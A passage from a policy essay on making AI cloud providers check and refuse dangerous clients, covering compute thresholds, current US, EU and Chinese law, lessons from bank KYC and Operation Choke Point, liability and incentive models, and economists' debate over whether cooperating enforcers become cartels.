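A provider can estimate the total from its own bills. Suppose a client rents 40,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (a one followed by 15 zeros), and keeps them 34% busy. The client then runs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, it would take 85 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that a US executive order set soon afterwards. Egan and Heim propose alarms at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this client would reach around days 43 and 68. If the client reached the threshold without passing the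 checks, the provider would end its access.

They expected few surprises in practice. Orders of this size run to tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, and most clients are either far below the threshold or far above it. The procedure itself might run as follows:

1. The client gives its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, and a list of directors and board members.
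2. It names its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers.
3. The provider checks these details against official registers in the client's country and its own.
4. The client explains in general terms what the computing is for and whether it will sublet any.
5. The provider compares the client with a government list of warning signs, such as a place on a sanctions list, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing than the leading models needed. It reports any match to the government.
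6. The provider keeps records, watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, and shares warnings with other providers.

A match leads to a report but not automatically to a refusal. Refusals would come from separate rules, such as an export control that bars companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, from renting above the threshold without a licence.

A client could evade the checks by splitting its work among providers. The client above might train for 21 days at each of four providers, so that each saw only a quarter of the threshold and none was alerted. Heim and colleagues would therefore also measure how fast a client is computing. A client with 40,000 chips could reach the threshold within three months, so it deserves attention from its first day. Warnings shared between providers would also help, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors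 can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim are somewhat reassured by an official statement that companies may share information about cyberattacks.

A more serious problem is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Egan and Heim cite estimates that the computing used in training doubles every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest jobs would become 8 to 64 times larger in three years, so a threshold set in 2023 would soon catch many ordinary firms. But better methods also let developers get the same ability from less computing, so a regulator who raises the threshold to spare those firms may exempt models as capable as the ones that originally worried it. Egan and Heim recommend regular reviews, but no single threshold can solve both problems. They also accept that the scheme would miss smaller specialised models, some of which already raised concerns about chemical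 and biological weapons.

### What binds a provider in October 2026

The first American attempt to require identity checks was aimed at hacking. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify and record the identity of foreign account holders. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added rules for AI. According to Heim and colleagues, it required developers to report training jobs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations, and cloud companies were to report foreign clients who trained frontier models.

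In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the cloud parts of both orders. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify every foreign client, however small. Critics of such broad checks, including a federal advisory committee, argued that the checks would do little against hackers, threaten privacy and put American providers at a disadvantage abroad. Under the rule, the government could have made providers restrict foreign clients with a record of malicious hacking, but it could not have made them stop a foreign client from training a model that might be misused later. The rule did not cover domestic clients.

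Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. His own 2021 order remained in force, so the Commerce Department could still finish the identity rule, but it does not appear to have done so.

Export controls have not filled the gap. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the Commerce Department's export bureau does not treat cloud computing as an export. A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may therefore be able to rent one in a data centre abroad. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the bureau require licences for remote access and punish violations. The bill still needed Senate approval and the President's signature.

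In June two congressmen, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a more modest measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies "legal clarity", which suggests that some now hesitate to report a client, let alone refuse one. Neither bill appears to have become law.

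The main duties now in force are these.

| Place | What the law requires | Must a cloud company find out who its AI clients are? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuse people and firms under sanctions; do not knowingly support certain foreign weapons or military-intelligence work without a licence; report child sexual abuse material | No general duty |
| California | Large AI developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No |
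| European Union | Makers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks; hosting companies must handle complaints about illegal content and report suspected crimes that threaten life | No general duty |
| United Kingdom | No general AI statute; sanctions law applies, as it does in the EU | No general duty |
| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public, including through APIs, must act against users who break the law, keep records and report them | Real-name rules cover many online services |

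California nearly adopted a stronger rule. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any client buying enough computing to train a very large model, and to be able to cut that client off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the law California passed a year later left those duties out. The EU's AI Act sets a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the resulting duties fall on whoever makes the model. A cloud company that only rents out the machines does not have to check that its client has complied.

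Only China's system, among those in the table, imposes a general duty on providers to act against AI clients who break the law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, list warnings, restricted functions, suspension and termination. These are similar to the steps in Anthropic's usage policy, except that Chinese providers must act. The measures also forbid content that threatens state power or national unity, so Chinese companies enforce political censorship and safety rules through the same procedure.

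American cloud companies must refuse clients under sanctions, but no federal law requires them to ask their other clients what they are training. No law requires them to cut off a client merely for breaking their usage policies. Officials can still intervene case by case, as they did when they blocked foreign users from two Anthropic models, but such interventions don't impose a standing duty on providers.

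### What bank checks cost and what they achieve

KYC proposals borrow from rules that banks have followed for decades. Under the American rules, as Egan and Heim summarise them, a bank must identify each customer, find out who really owns any corporate customer, judge how risky each customer is, and look more closely at the risky ones. It must then monitor the account and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

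Suppose a florist who normally deposits $3,000 a week receives $90,000 from a company founded the month before. The bank asks her to explain. If her answer doesn't make sense, the bank files a report, without having to prove that anybody committed a crime.

International pressure keeps the national rules roughly consistent. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations and names countries that fail to apply them. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Cloud computing has no equivalent body, although Egan and Heim favor creating one, as do Heim and colleagues in a later paper.

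Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. If it is even roughly right, companies' U.S. spending was well over 100 times FinCEN's 2024 budget of $229 million, which helps explain why governments find having companies do the enforcement attractive.

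Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost far less, because it would apply to a small number of clients who already employ lawyers. That's plausible for companies spending $50 million on a training job, but the same reasoning would not apply to a rule requiring API providers to check every small firm that wants to call a model.

The evidence that enforcement made banks comply is clearer than the evidence that it reduced crime. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and banks largely ignored them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports from banks rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so someone with $27,000 in cash could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. Congress has since made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Splitting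 up the training of a large model is harder, because the chips had to be close together when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, but a determined client could still move the job from one provider to the next.

Other customers hide behind shell companies, which exist mostly on paper. A rule due to take effect in January 2024 required American companies to tell FinCEN who owned them, and Egan and Heim hoped it would also help cloud companies identify these customers. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of that help.

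None of this shows how much crime the checks prevent. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. That figure understates the benefit, because it leaves out criminals who gave up or had to pay more to hide their money. Still, it's a poor return for such an expensive system, and a reason to be cautious about promising that KYC checks will keep dangerous clients off the cloud. The banking record better supports a narrower claim, that companies will collect and report information if regulators actually punish them for failing to.

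### The lesson of Operation Choke Point

Once governments could make banks monitor their customers, officials used that power for other purposes. Broughel recounts how the US Justice Department launched Operation Choke Point in 2013 and pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other legal businesses that the Obama administration disliked. The department ended the programme in 2017 after acknowledging that it was hurting legitimate businesses. Later the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, sent letters urging banks to hold off on serving cryptocurrency clients. The industry called this Operation Choke Point 2.0.

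This history is a strong objection to making cloud companies enforcers. A bank that depends on its supervisor's goodwill may drop a customer after an informal request, and the customer may never find out why. A KYC scheme for computing would give officials similar power over cloud companies. It would also create the files, staff and regular contacts that an official could use to make such a request.

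Broughel answers that the problem was the choice of targets, not the technique of reaching people through companies they depend on. No statute would have let officials act directly against payday lenders, so they used bank supervision to get around the law. He therefore accepts such schemes only when the law openly authorizes them and they target conduct that nobody defends.

The demand for open law seems right, because a refused client can read a published rule and challenge it in court, but has little to challenge when the government privately asks a provider to refuse service. The test of "conduct no one defends" is harder to apply to AI. No one defends stealing card numbers, but people disagree about whether it is wrong to train a very large model without telling the government, which is the conduct the KYC proposals mostly address.

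Broughel's reply also leaves out a problem that can arise without any misconduct by officials. Suppose a provider makes a $1,000 yearly profit from each of 500 small biology companies. It believes one of them is dangerous, can't tell which, and expects a $1 million fine for serving it. The expected fine is $2,000 per client, twice the profit, so the provider drops all 500. The 499 honest companies lose their service even though nobody in government asked for that. Bankers call this de-risking. A law can reduce it by punishing providers for skipping specified checks instead of for every dangerous client they miss, though some dangerous clients will then pass the checks.

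Laidlaw criticises traditional gatekeeper theory for treating the people whom gatekeepers control mainly as possible wrongdoers and paying little attention to their rights. Kraakman did consider the harm to innocent people, but that doesn't entitle a refused client to reasons or a hearing. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, raises a related concern about the growing number of large firms that must police other businesses. He thinks the approach could help regulators who are short of resources, but warns that bad design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". The appeal process that Heim and colleagues mention would help prevent this if it worked quickly enough to save a small firm that had lost access to computing.

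Broughel also suggests that compute providers and payment companies collect a small fee on every transaction an AI agent makes, which wouldn't require providers to judge anyone. At a tenth of a cent per transaction, the fee would come to $2 a day for a hotel program that makes 2,000 transactions a day, and $100,000 for an agent that tries 100 million stolen card numbers. The fee would deter abuse that depends on high volume, but it would do little to deter a client who could do serious harm with a few dozen requests.

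## The view that providers will not protect people who are not their clients

The case against relying on providers starts from the fact that a provider enforcing safety rules has to protect other people from its own paying clients. Nozick's protection agencies, by contrast, defend the clients who pay them against outsiders.

Most victims in Nozick's story had an agency to take their side. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written email has no such agency. Even if she uses a chatbot herself, its provider does not pursue fraudsters for her. The fraudster's provider receives his monthly payments and may never learn that she exists.

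### A client worth $2 million

In a hypothetical example, a client brings its provider $2 million a year in profit. Each year there is a 1% chance that the client's use of AI will cause $500 million of harm to people who have no contract with the provider, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. People as a whole would be better off if the client lost access, unless the client gains more than $3 million a year from the service.

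Suppose lawsuits, lost business and bad publicity would cost the provider 5% of any harm that occurred. If the expected harm is $5 million a year, the provider expects to lose $250,000 a year by serving the client and to earn $2 million, so it keeps the client. It would refuse only if it bore more than 40% of the harm, because its expected loss would then exceed $2 million.

Refusing a client is an expensive precaution, and the provider has cheaper ones. For $300,000 a year, it might monitor the client closely enough to halve the risk, which would spare strangers $2.5 million in harm. A provider that bears 5% of the harm would save only $125,000, so it doesn't pay for the monitoring. It would pay if it bore more than 12%, so a modest increase in its share could improve monitoring well before it led to any refusals.

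These sums assume that a refused client gives up. If diversion, the chance that the client gets equivalent service from another provider, is 80%, refusal prevents only $1 million of expected harm and still costs the provider $2 million. Even a provider that gave the strangers' losses the same weight as its own would keep the client. It would refuse only if diversion were below 60%. But a provider that also gave its competitors' profits equal weight would refuse even at 80%, because a competitor would gain an expected $1.6 million of the lost $2 million. The two companies together would give up only $400,000 to prevent $1 million of harm.

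If all the main providers refuse together, diversion might fall to 10%, and they would prevent $4.5 million of harm while giving up $2 million in profit. But each provider in the group would be tempted to secretly take the client, because it would earn the $2 million and bear only 5% of the extra $4.5 million of harm, or $225,000.

A provider that counted strangers' losses in full would not accept a client the others had refused, since it would cause $4.5 million of harm to earn $2 million. Five such providers could keep to a joint refusal if each trusted the other four. But if one of the five were an ordinary provider, it would accept the client, and the others would then have little reason to keep refusing.

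### How liability changes the decision

A law could instead make whoever serves the client pay for the harm it causes. A provider that expects to pay $5 million a year for a client that brings in $2 million would refuse the client. It would refuse even if it were certain that a competitor would accept, because the competitor would then have to pay for the harm. The competitor would make the same calculation and refuse too. Diversion would fall without the providers having to trust each other or reach an agreement.

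A short formula shows why. Let *H* be the expected harm per year, *P* the profit from the client, and *D* diversion. Let *s* be the share of the harm that reaches the provider whoever serves the client, such as damage to its other customers. Let *L* be the share that it pays only because it served the client. The provider refuses when

*L* × *H* + *s* × (1 − *D*) × *H* > *P*

Diversion reduces the second term but not the first. With diversion at 80% and no liability, the provider keeps the client even if *s* is 100%. With liability, it refuses whenever *L* is above 40%.

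Liability still has two gaps. First, providers, like AI agents, can be judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay the damages they owe. A provider with only $50 million in assets expects to pay at most $500,000 a year, so it takes the client. In this example, a provider needs $200 million at stake before the threat of liability deters it. A liability rule could therefore push dangerous clients towards the poorest providers, unless the law also required providers to hold capital or insurance. Second, refusing a client prevents very little harm if the client can go to a foreign provider.

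*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a more general version of the problem. A platform charges firms a price for access to users. Some firms are safe and others are harmful. The harmful firms gain more from each transaction but cause more damage than the transaction is worth. The platform can't tell the firms apart at first, but it can pay for audits that identify a share of the harmful ones, which it then blocks. Catching more of them costs increasingly more, and catching all of them is impossible. Hua and Spier mostly describe the victims as the platform's users, but note that the analysis is the same for bystanders.

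Suppose a provider charges every client $10,000, which is all the service is worth to an honest client. A harmful client values it at $12,000, causes an expected $20,000 of damage, and has no money to pay for that damage. If the provider isn't liable, it earns $10,000 from each harmful client and does no auditing. If it must pay for all the damage, it expects to lose $10,000 on each harmful client, so it starts auditing to find them.

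Hua and Spier find that full liability can lead to too much auditing. In this example, keeping a harmful client costs society $8,000 (the $20,000 of damage minus the $12,000 of benefit), but under full liability it costs the provider $10,000. Making the provider pay 90% of the damage would give it the right incentive. This result depends on counting the harmful client's own gain as a benefit to society. That seems fair for a careless hotel chain, but most people would give a fraudster's gains no weight, and full liability would then give the provider exactly the right incentive.

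If clients can pay for the damage they cause, the provider may not need to be liable. Suppose the harmful client expects to pay for half of the $20,000 in damage it causes. The service is then worth only $2,000 to it. An honest client, which causes an expected $1,000 of damage and also pays for half, still values the service at $9,500. A price of $9,500 therefore keeps the harmful client away without any inspection. Provider liability matters most when the client has no assets or is beyond the reach of a court.

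In another version of the model, users decide whether to buy from the firms, and the platform's incentive to audit depends on who is harmed. If users can see how carefully the platform audits and take all the harm into account, they pay less on a risky platform, which gives the platform enough reason to audit even without liability. If the harm falls entirely on other people, users ignore it and this incentive disappears. However, the basic model has only one platform, so a blocked firm has nowhere else to go, which makes each block more effective than it would be in a market where firms can switch.

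### When a large provider has reason to act alone

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), a study of free-riding within groups, the economist Mancur Olson pointed out that one member may get such a large share of the benefit that he would pay the entire cost himself. Olson called such a group privileged. If one landlord owns five of the ten flats in the building that needs a £200 lock, the lock is worth £250 to him, so he buys it and the other five households get it for nothing.

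Olson developed a related idea in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). A lobby whose members earn 1% of a country's income bears about 1% of the damage when it wins a wasteful privilege, so it gains from the privilege unless the damage is more than 100 times what it wins. A lobby that represents half the country has what Olson called an encompassing interest. It bears half the damage, so it has reason to be much more careful.

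A very large provider could have an encompassing interest in preventing misuse if many of the potential victims were its own clients. The overlap has to be larger than it first appears, because a provider loses less than a dollar for each dollar a client loses. If half the losses from a fraud fall on hotels that rent from the provider, and each dollar they lose costs the provider ten cents in cancelled business, the provider bears 5% of the harm, no more than in the example above.

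A provider bears a much larger share of the harm when a client attacks the provider's own infrastructure. Suppose a client uses a model to look for flaws in the software that runs a provider's data centres. If 60% of the harm would fall on the provider's customers, and the provider would lose 80 cents for each dollar of that harm through repairs, refunds and departing customers, it would bear 48% of the total harm. That would be enough to make the provider refuse the client if the client could not go elsewhere.

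With diversion at 80%, the provider would still keep a client whose expected harm was $5 million, since refusing would save it only $480,000. It would refuse a client whose expected harm was $25 million, since that would save it $2.4 million. A large market share also tends to reduce diversion, because a refused client has fewer places to try. A larger provider therefore has more reason to act alone, both because more of the victims are its clients and because its refusals are harder to get around.

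Providers' incentive to protect their own clients works for companies on the same cloud but much less well for the public. Cowen and Pearson put the number of people who use AI systems at close to a billion, so many victims of AI-assisted fraud are probably customers of an AI company. But being a customer protects them only if the harm changes what they pay the provider. A pensioner who uses a chatbot for recipes won't cancel it because of a fraudulent email, particularly if she doesn't know what software wrote the email.

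Olson also expected smaller members of a group to free-ride on the largest. If one big provider screens carefully to protect its own customers, smaller ones can accept the clients it turns away and still benefit from a safer internet. The large provider may tolerate this, but only while its own share of the benefit covers what it spends on screening.

### Splitting safety work between model makers and their clients

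A provider can also free-ride on the firms that build products with its model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this as a game between a company that makes a general-purpose model and a firm that adapts it for a particular use. The model maker first brings the model up to some level of safety, and the second firm can then add more. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two firms share, but doubling a firm's safety effort quadruples its cost. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both, and a firm that can't meet its minimum at a profit leaves the market.

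In the simplest version, the firms invest only in safety, each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, and both firms have the same costs. If they split the revenue equally, the formulas give the following results.

| Rule | Safety added by model maker | Safety added by application firm | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Application firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
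| Application firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Model maker must reach 0.50 and application firm 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule aimed at the application firm alone makes the product slightly less safe than no rule. The model maker knows that the application firm must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it stops working on safety and leaves all of that work to the application firm. A weaker rule can make the product even less safe. If the minimum is 0.4, the model maker still does no safety work, and final safety falls to 0.4. If the minimum is below 0.375, the model maker goes back to doing its part, and the rule makes no difference.

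Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets some. In a fuller version, where the firms also invest in the model's performance, such a rule can backfire whenever both firms would have put some effort into both safety and performance without regulation. A rule that applies only to the model maker does not backfire.

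When strict enough rules bind both firms, each can do more, knowing that the other must also do its part. Both earn higher profits, although neither would have kept a private promise to do the extra work. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

Laufer explains the research plainly in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article in Fast Company Middle East, and reports that the work has since appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. He therefore thinks it's a mistake to look for the one company best placed to prevent harm. By contrast, one of Curl and Rozenshtein's principles for designing AI laws is to give responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent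 the harm most cheaply.

The model is less informative about non-clients, because it assumes that safety earns money. A hotel will pay more for a program that never insults its guests, but not for one that a criminal can't use against pensioners. If no customer pays for that kind of safety, both firms may do nothing about it without regulation, and a minimum standard then can't backfire because there is no effort for them to reduce. But the more favorable result no longer holds either. Neither firm earns anything from the other's work to protect strangers, so a strict rule is only a cost to both, and they have reason to lobby against it.

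Contracts could produce the same free-riding as a weak law. AWS requires the hotel-software firm to suspend a clerk who breaks its terms, and a provider that relies on clients to do this has less reason to look for misuse itself. The model suggests that providers have an incentive to free-ride, but it isn't evidence that AWS has done so.

### Reputation, regulators, staff and insurers

Defenders of voluntary enforcement can reply that 5% is far too low, because a scandal could ruin a provider's reputation as well as bring lawsuits and drive away a few customers. Reputation alone would make the provider in the example refuse only if it expected to lose $200 million in the event of a disaster. A large company whose model had helped cause $500 million of damage might well lose that much, as business customers left to avoid embarrassment. The loss would fall mainly on the provider that had served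 the client, so diversion would not weaken the incentive to refuse much.

But the same expected harm can also come from many small losses. Suppose a client is certain to steal $100 each from 50,000 pensioners. The total is again $5 million, but few of the victims will ever know that AI was involved, let alone which provider supplied it. A provider's concern for its reputation protects non-clients from disasters that journalists can trace to it, but does little to protect them from small thefts.

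Fear of regulation is a weaker motive than it seems, because a new law would bind every provider. Refusing a dangerous client makes a scandal less likely only to the extent that the client can't find service elsewhere. The company that refuses bears the full burden, while its competitors share the benefit of avoiding regulation. The largest companies still have the most reason to act, because they have the most to lose from a strict law. Their actions can help non-clients whom politicians care about, but these may not include victims in other countries.

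Employees, however, may care about strangers for their own sake, and they can make a client expensive to keep. If five engineers quit over a client and each costs $400,000 to replace, the provider's annual profit from that client is gone. This pressure can protect non-clients directly, but only when staff know what a client is doing, and automated systems deal with most clients. Managers can also reply that a less careful company will take the business if theirs doesn't. With diversion at 80%, they would be right four times out of five. That doesn't settle whether an engineer should want to take part, but it makes it harder for her to argue that refusing will save anybody.

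Insurers would have a financial interest in careful screening. An insurer that covered a provider for harm to outsiders could charge it more for lax checks or make it pay the first part of any loss. Cowen and Pearson warn that insurance can make the insured less careful and works only if premiums follow risk. Insurance should work better for providers than for AI agents, because a cloud company can't shed its record of past losses by changing identity as easily as an agent might. But liability insurance covers what the insured legally owes. If a defrauded pensioner has no legal claim against the provider, the insurer doesn't have to pay, so it has no reason to ask about screening.

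### What a victim can claim today

American law gives outsiders few clear claims against a provider for what its clients do. The Supreme Court made one kind of claim harder on 25 March 2026, in a music piracy case. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* reports that Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet service provider, citing more than 163,000 notices of infringement. They argued that Cox knowingly kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees, while it cut off customers who didn't pay. If they were right, Cox acted like the provider in the example. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, and an appeals court agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

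The Supreme Court took a narrower view. It held that a company is liable for contributing to someone else's infringement only if it intended the infringement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company induced the infringement or offered a service "tailored to that infringement". A company that keeps serving a customer it knows is pirating is not liable for that alone. The decision concerns copyright and doesn't settle what an AI provider owes the victim of a fraud or a cyberattack. But if courts applied the same test to those cases, a provider could knowingly keep a dangerous client and owe the client's victims nothing, as long as its service had ordinary uses.

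Hua and Spier note that in the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for content their participants create. A company that only rents out machines has a fairly good argument that this protection applies to it, but an API provider has a weaker one because its own model writes the text. In the European Union, platforms may avoid liability for illegal content they don't know about, which again gives them a reason not to look too closely.

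Courts have also disagreed about Amazon's responsibility for goods that other companies sell on its site. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that Amazon was not a traditional seller and so was not strictly liable (liable without proof of fault). California courts reached the opposite conclusion in cases about a laptop battery in 2020 and a hoverboard in 2021. In the hoverboard case, the court reasoned that Amazon was well placed to reduce accidents at reasonable cost. A court could reason similarly about an API provider, but a defective battery harms people in ordinary use, whereas a fraudster deliberately misuses a model that may be working as designed.

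A few laws do let people who are not clients request action directly. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes when somebody notifies them, even if the person depicted is not a customer. But this requirement applies to the site where the image appears, so the company whose model produced the image can keep serving the person who asked for it.

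Even if a victim won damages from AWS, AWS's standard contract would require the client to cover the loss. This weakens the effect of liability less than it seems to, because a client with money would pay for its own misconduct and so has a reason to be careful. If the client had no money, AWS would bear the loss itself, and that is the case in which Hua and Spier find provider liability useful.

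Dean Ball opposes holding model developers liable for their customers' misuse. In a 2025 essay for Hyperdimensional, he points out that America has removed or severely limited this kind of liability for railways, telecommunications, electricity and the internet. He expects AI to support a large part of the economy, and thinks no company could carry the risk of everything its customers do.

Ball also distrusts the way plaintiffs choose whom to sue. He imagines a struggling company that tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and a few of them then defame competitors. The company, the start-up that built the agents and the developer of the underlying model might all share the blame. A defamed competitor will sue whoever has the most money, probably the developer, and a single judge may end up setting the rule for the whole industry.

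Spier and Van Loo (2024) reach the opposite conclusion about online platforms, arguing that economics does not justify broad protection from liability, because platforms make money from bad actors and can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm. Ball's objection is strongest in cases like the one he describes, where the company that gave the order is easy to find and can probably pay, and much weaker when the client is a gang abroad or a shell company. Courts could accept most of his argument and still hold a provider liable for damage that its client can't pay for, at least where the provider skipped checks it could easily have made.

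Ball would still give developers some duties. They could opt into certification by competing private bodies, which the government would oversee, and those that stayed out would remain subject to ordinary lawsuits. The certifiers might set better technical standards than a jury would. But they would be competing for AI companies' business, and a certifier that was strict in order to protect other people could lose clients to a more lenient one. The government would have to prevent this, because the people at risk would not be the certifiers' clients either.

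## The view that a few enforcing providers would become a cartel

Several providers acting together can keep out a client whom none of them could keep out alone. But companies that can agree on whom to refuse might also agree on what to charge, or on which new competitor to exclude. The same problem affects the private protection agencies in Nozick's story, so economists have argued about it since 1992. Tyler Cowen, who much later co-wrote the essay on untethered agents, started the argument.

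### Why agencies that cooperate might collude

A cartel is a group of firms that agree not to compete, usually so that they can charge more. Most cartels are fragile because a member secretly cuts its price to win business from the others, or a new firm enters and undercuts them all. Cowen (1992) argued in *Law as a Public Good* that neither would do much to help the customers of protection agencies, because protection is a network industry, in which rival firms must deal with one another for their products to be worth buying.

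A protection agency's clients care whether other agencies honor its decisions, because it can settle very little for them otherwise. If the other agencies expel a member for cutting its prices, its clients will therefore leave. If they refuse to admit a new agency, it will struggle to find clients however low its prices are. Supermarket customers, by contrast, don't care whether their store is in a price war with a competitor. Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, noted that a network still leaves a cartel with the problem of dividing the profits. Large firms tend to like their present shares, while small firms want to grow.

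Cowen's conclusion was awkward for libertarians who wanted to replace the state with competing agencies. He argued that the agencies would fight unless they could cooperate, and that if they could cooperate, they could also collude. Because they would control most of the force in society, their cartel could tax people much as a government does.

David Friedman, who had defended private agencies in a 1973 book, replied to Cowen in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). According to *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009), Friedman agreed that agencies would have contracts with each other but expected each contract to be between two agencies. Twenty agencies could have 190 such contracts, none of which would give anyone the power to throw a firm out of the industry. He also expected outlaw agencies to lose customers without any coordination among the others,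 because constant fighting is expensive. And he thought there would be a great many agencies, which would make collusion harder.

Cowen's *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* pointed out that an outlaw agency might attract customers such as burglars by promising never to hand over a guilty client. Cowen agreed that such an agency would fail, but only because the others would threaten it or cut off relations with it, and they could do the same to an agency that undercut their prices. He also argued that having many agencies would not prevent collusion, since the world's many police forces and local governments still collude. The relevant number is how many independent bodies can make a final decision. If there were too many agencies to organise a cartel, they would also be unable to organise the punishment of outlaws.

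### Why a shared standard is easier to keep than a price cartel

Caplan's outline had already argued that some joint refusals are harder to organise than others, but Cowen's rejoinder treats them all as equally hard. Caplan distinguished self-interested boycotts from altruistic ones. Nobody has to force a shopkeeper to stop dealing with a known thief, because the shopkeeper would lose money by continuing. In an altruistic boycott, such as refusing to deal with a firm because it charges too little, the firm that refuses gives up a profitable trade to help every other firm in the industry.

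*Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham, 2003) developed this into a distinction between agreements that are self-enforcing and agreements that are not. Suppose two agencies in a larger network, Able and Baker, must each decide whether to submit disputes between their clients to a shared arbitrator. The numbers are invented profits in millions of pounds a year, with Able's first.

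| Shared standard | Baker accepts arbitration | Baker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Able accepts arbitration** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Able refuses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Arbitration needs both sides to accept, so if either refuses, they fight and each gets a payoff of 1. Once both have accepted, a side that leaves lowers its own payoff by 3, so nobody has to punish it for leaving.

Now suppose that they already arbitrate their disputes and are considering a secret agreement to keep prices high.

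| Price cartel | Baker keeps its price high | Baker cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| **Able keeps its price high** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Able cuts its price** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Baker keeps its price high, Able earns 8 by cutting its own price and 6 by keeping the agreement. If Baker cuts its price, Able earns 4 by cutting too and only 2 by keeping the agreement. Able should cut either way, and so should Baker, so both earn 4 instead of 6. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Agencies could therefore keep the peace and still fail to fix prices.

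Banking history gives this argument some support. American banks formed clearinghouses, associations through which they settled cheques drawn on one another. Caplan and Stringham describe how a clearinghouse inspected its members' finances and could fine or expel the reckless ones, but Powell and Stringham's survey reports that clearinghouses did not enable banks to fix interest rates. Banks could also leave a clearing system that treated them badly. Some New England banks, tired of the Suffolk Bank's high-handed management of its clearing system, founded a rival, and many of the Suffolk's clients moved to it when it opened in 1858.

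### How shutting out newcomers changes the numbers

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accepted that collusion takes more cooperation than arbitration, but they thought the shared-standard table made arbitration look too easy. When a client of Able accuses a client of Baker, each agency does best if the other backs down, and both do worst if they fight. There are two stable outcomes, and in one of them the victim's agency gives in. An arbitrator can tell the agencies which of them should back down, but somebody has to choose the arbitrator, write the rules, decide which agencies belong to the network and expel those that ignore a ruling, whereas drivers can all keep to the right without organising anything like this.

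Cowen and Sutter then imagine a new agency called Young Guns. The members vote not to admit it and forbid one another to arbitrate with it, so Young Guns must either fight constantly or keep letting its clients down. Able might be tempted to make a separate deal with Young Guns to avoid the expense of conflict. If the payoffs match those of the price cartel, Able earns 6 when both members shut Young Guns out and 8 when only Able deals with it, so the payoffs alone would lead Able to make the deal.

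The network can reduce the payoff from dealing with Young Guns by expelling any member that does so. An expelled member loses access to arbitration, which lowers its payoff by 3, as in the shared-standard table. A member that deals alone then earns 5 instead of 8. If both members deal and the rest of the network expels both, each earns 1 instead of 4.

| Shutting out a newcomer | Baker shuts out Young Guns | Baker deals with Young Guns |
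|---|---|---|
| **Able shuts out Young Guns** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **Able deals with Young Guns** | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

Able now does better by shutting Young Guns out, whatever Baker does, because breaking the harmful agreement would mean losing the benefits of the harmless one.

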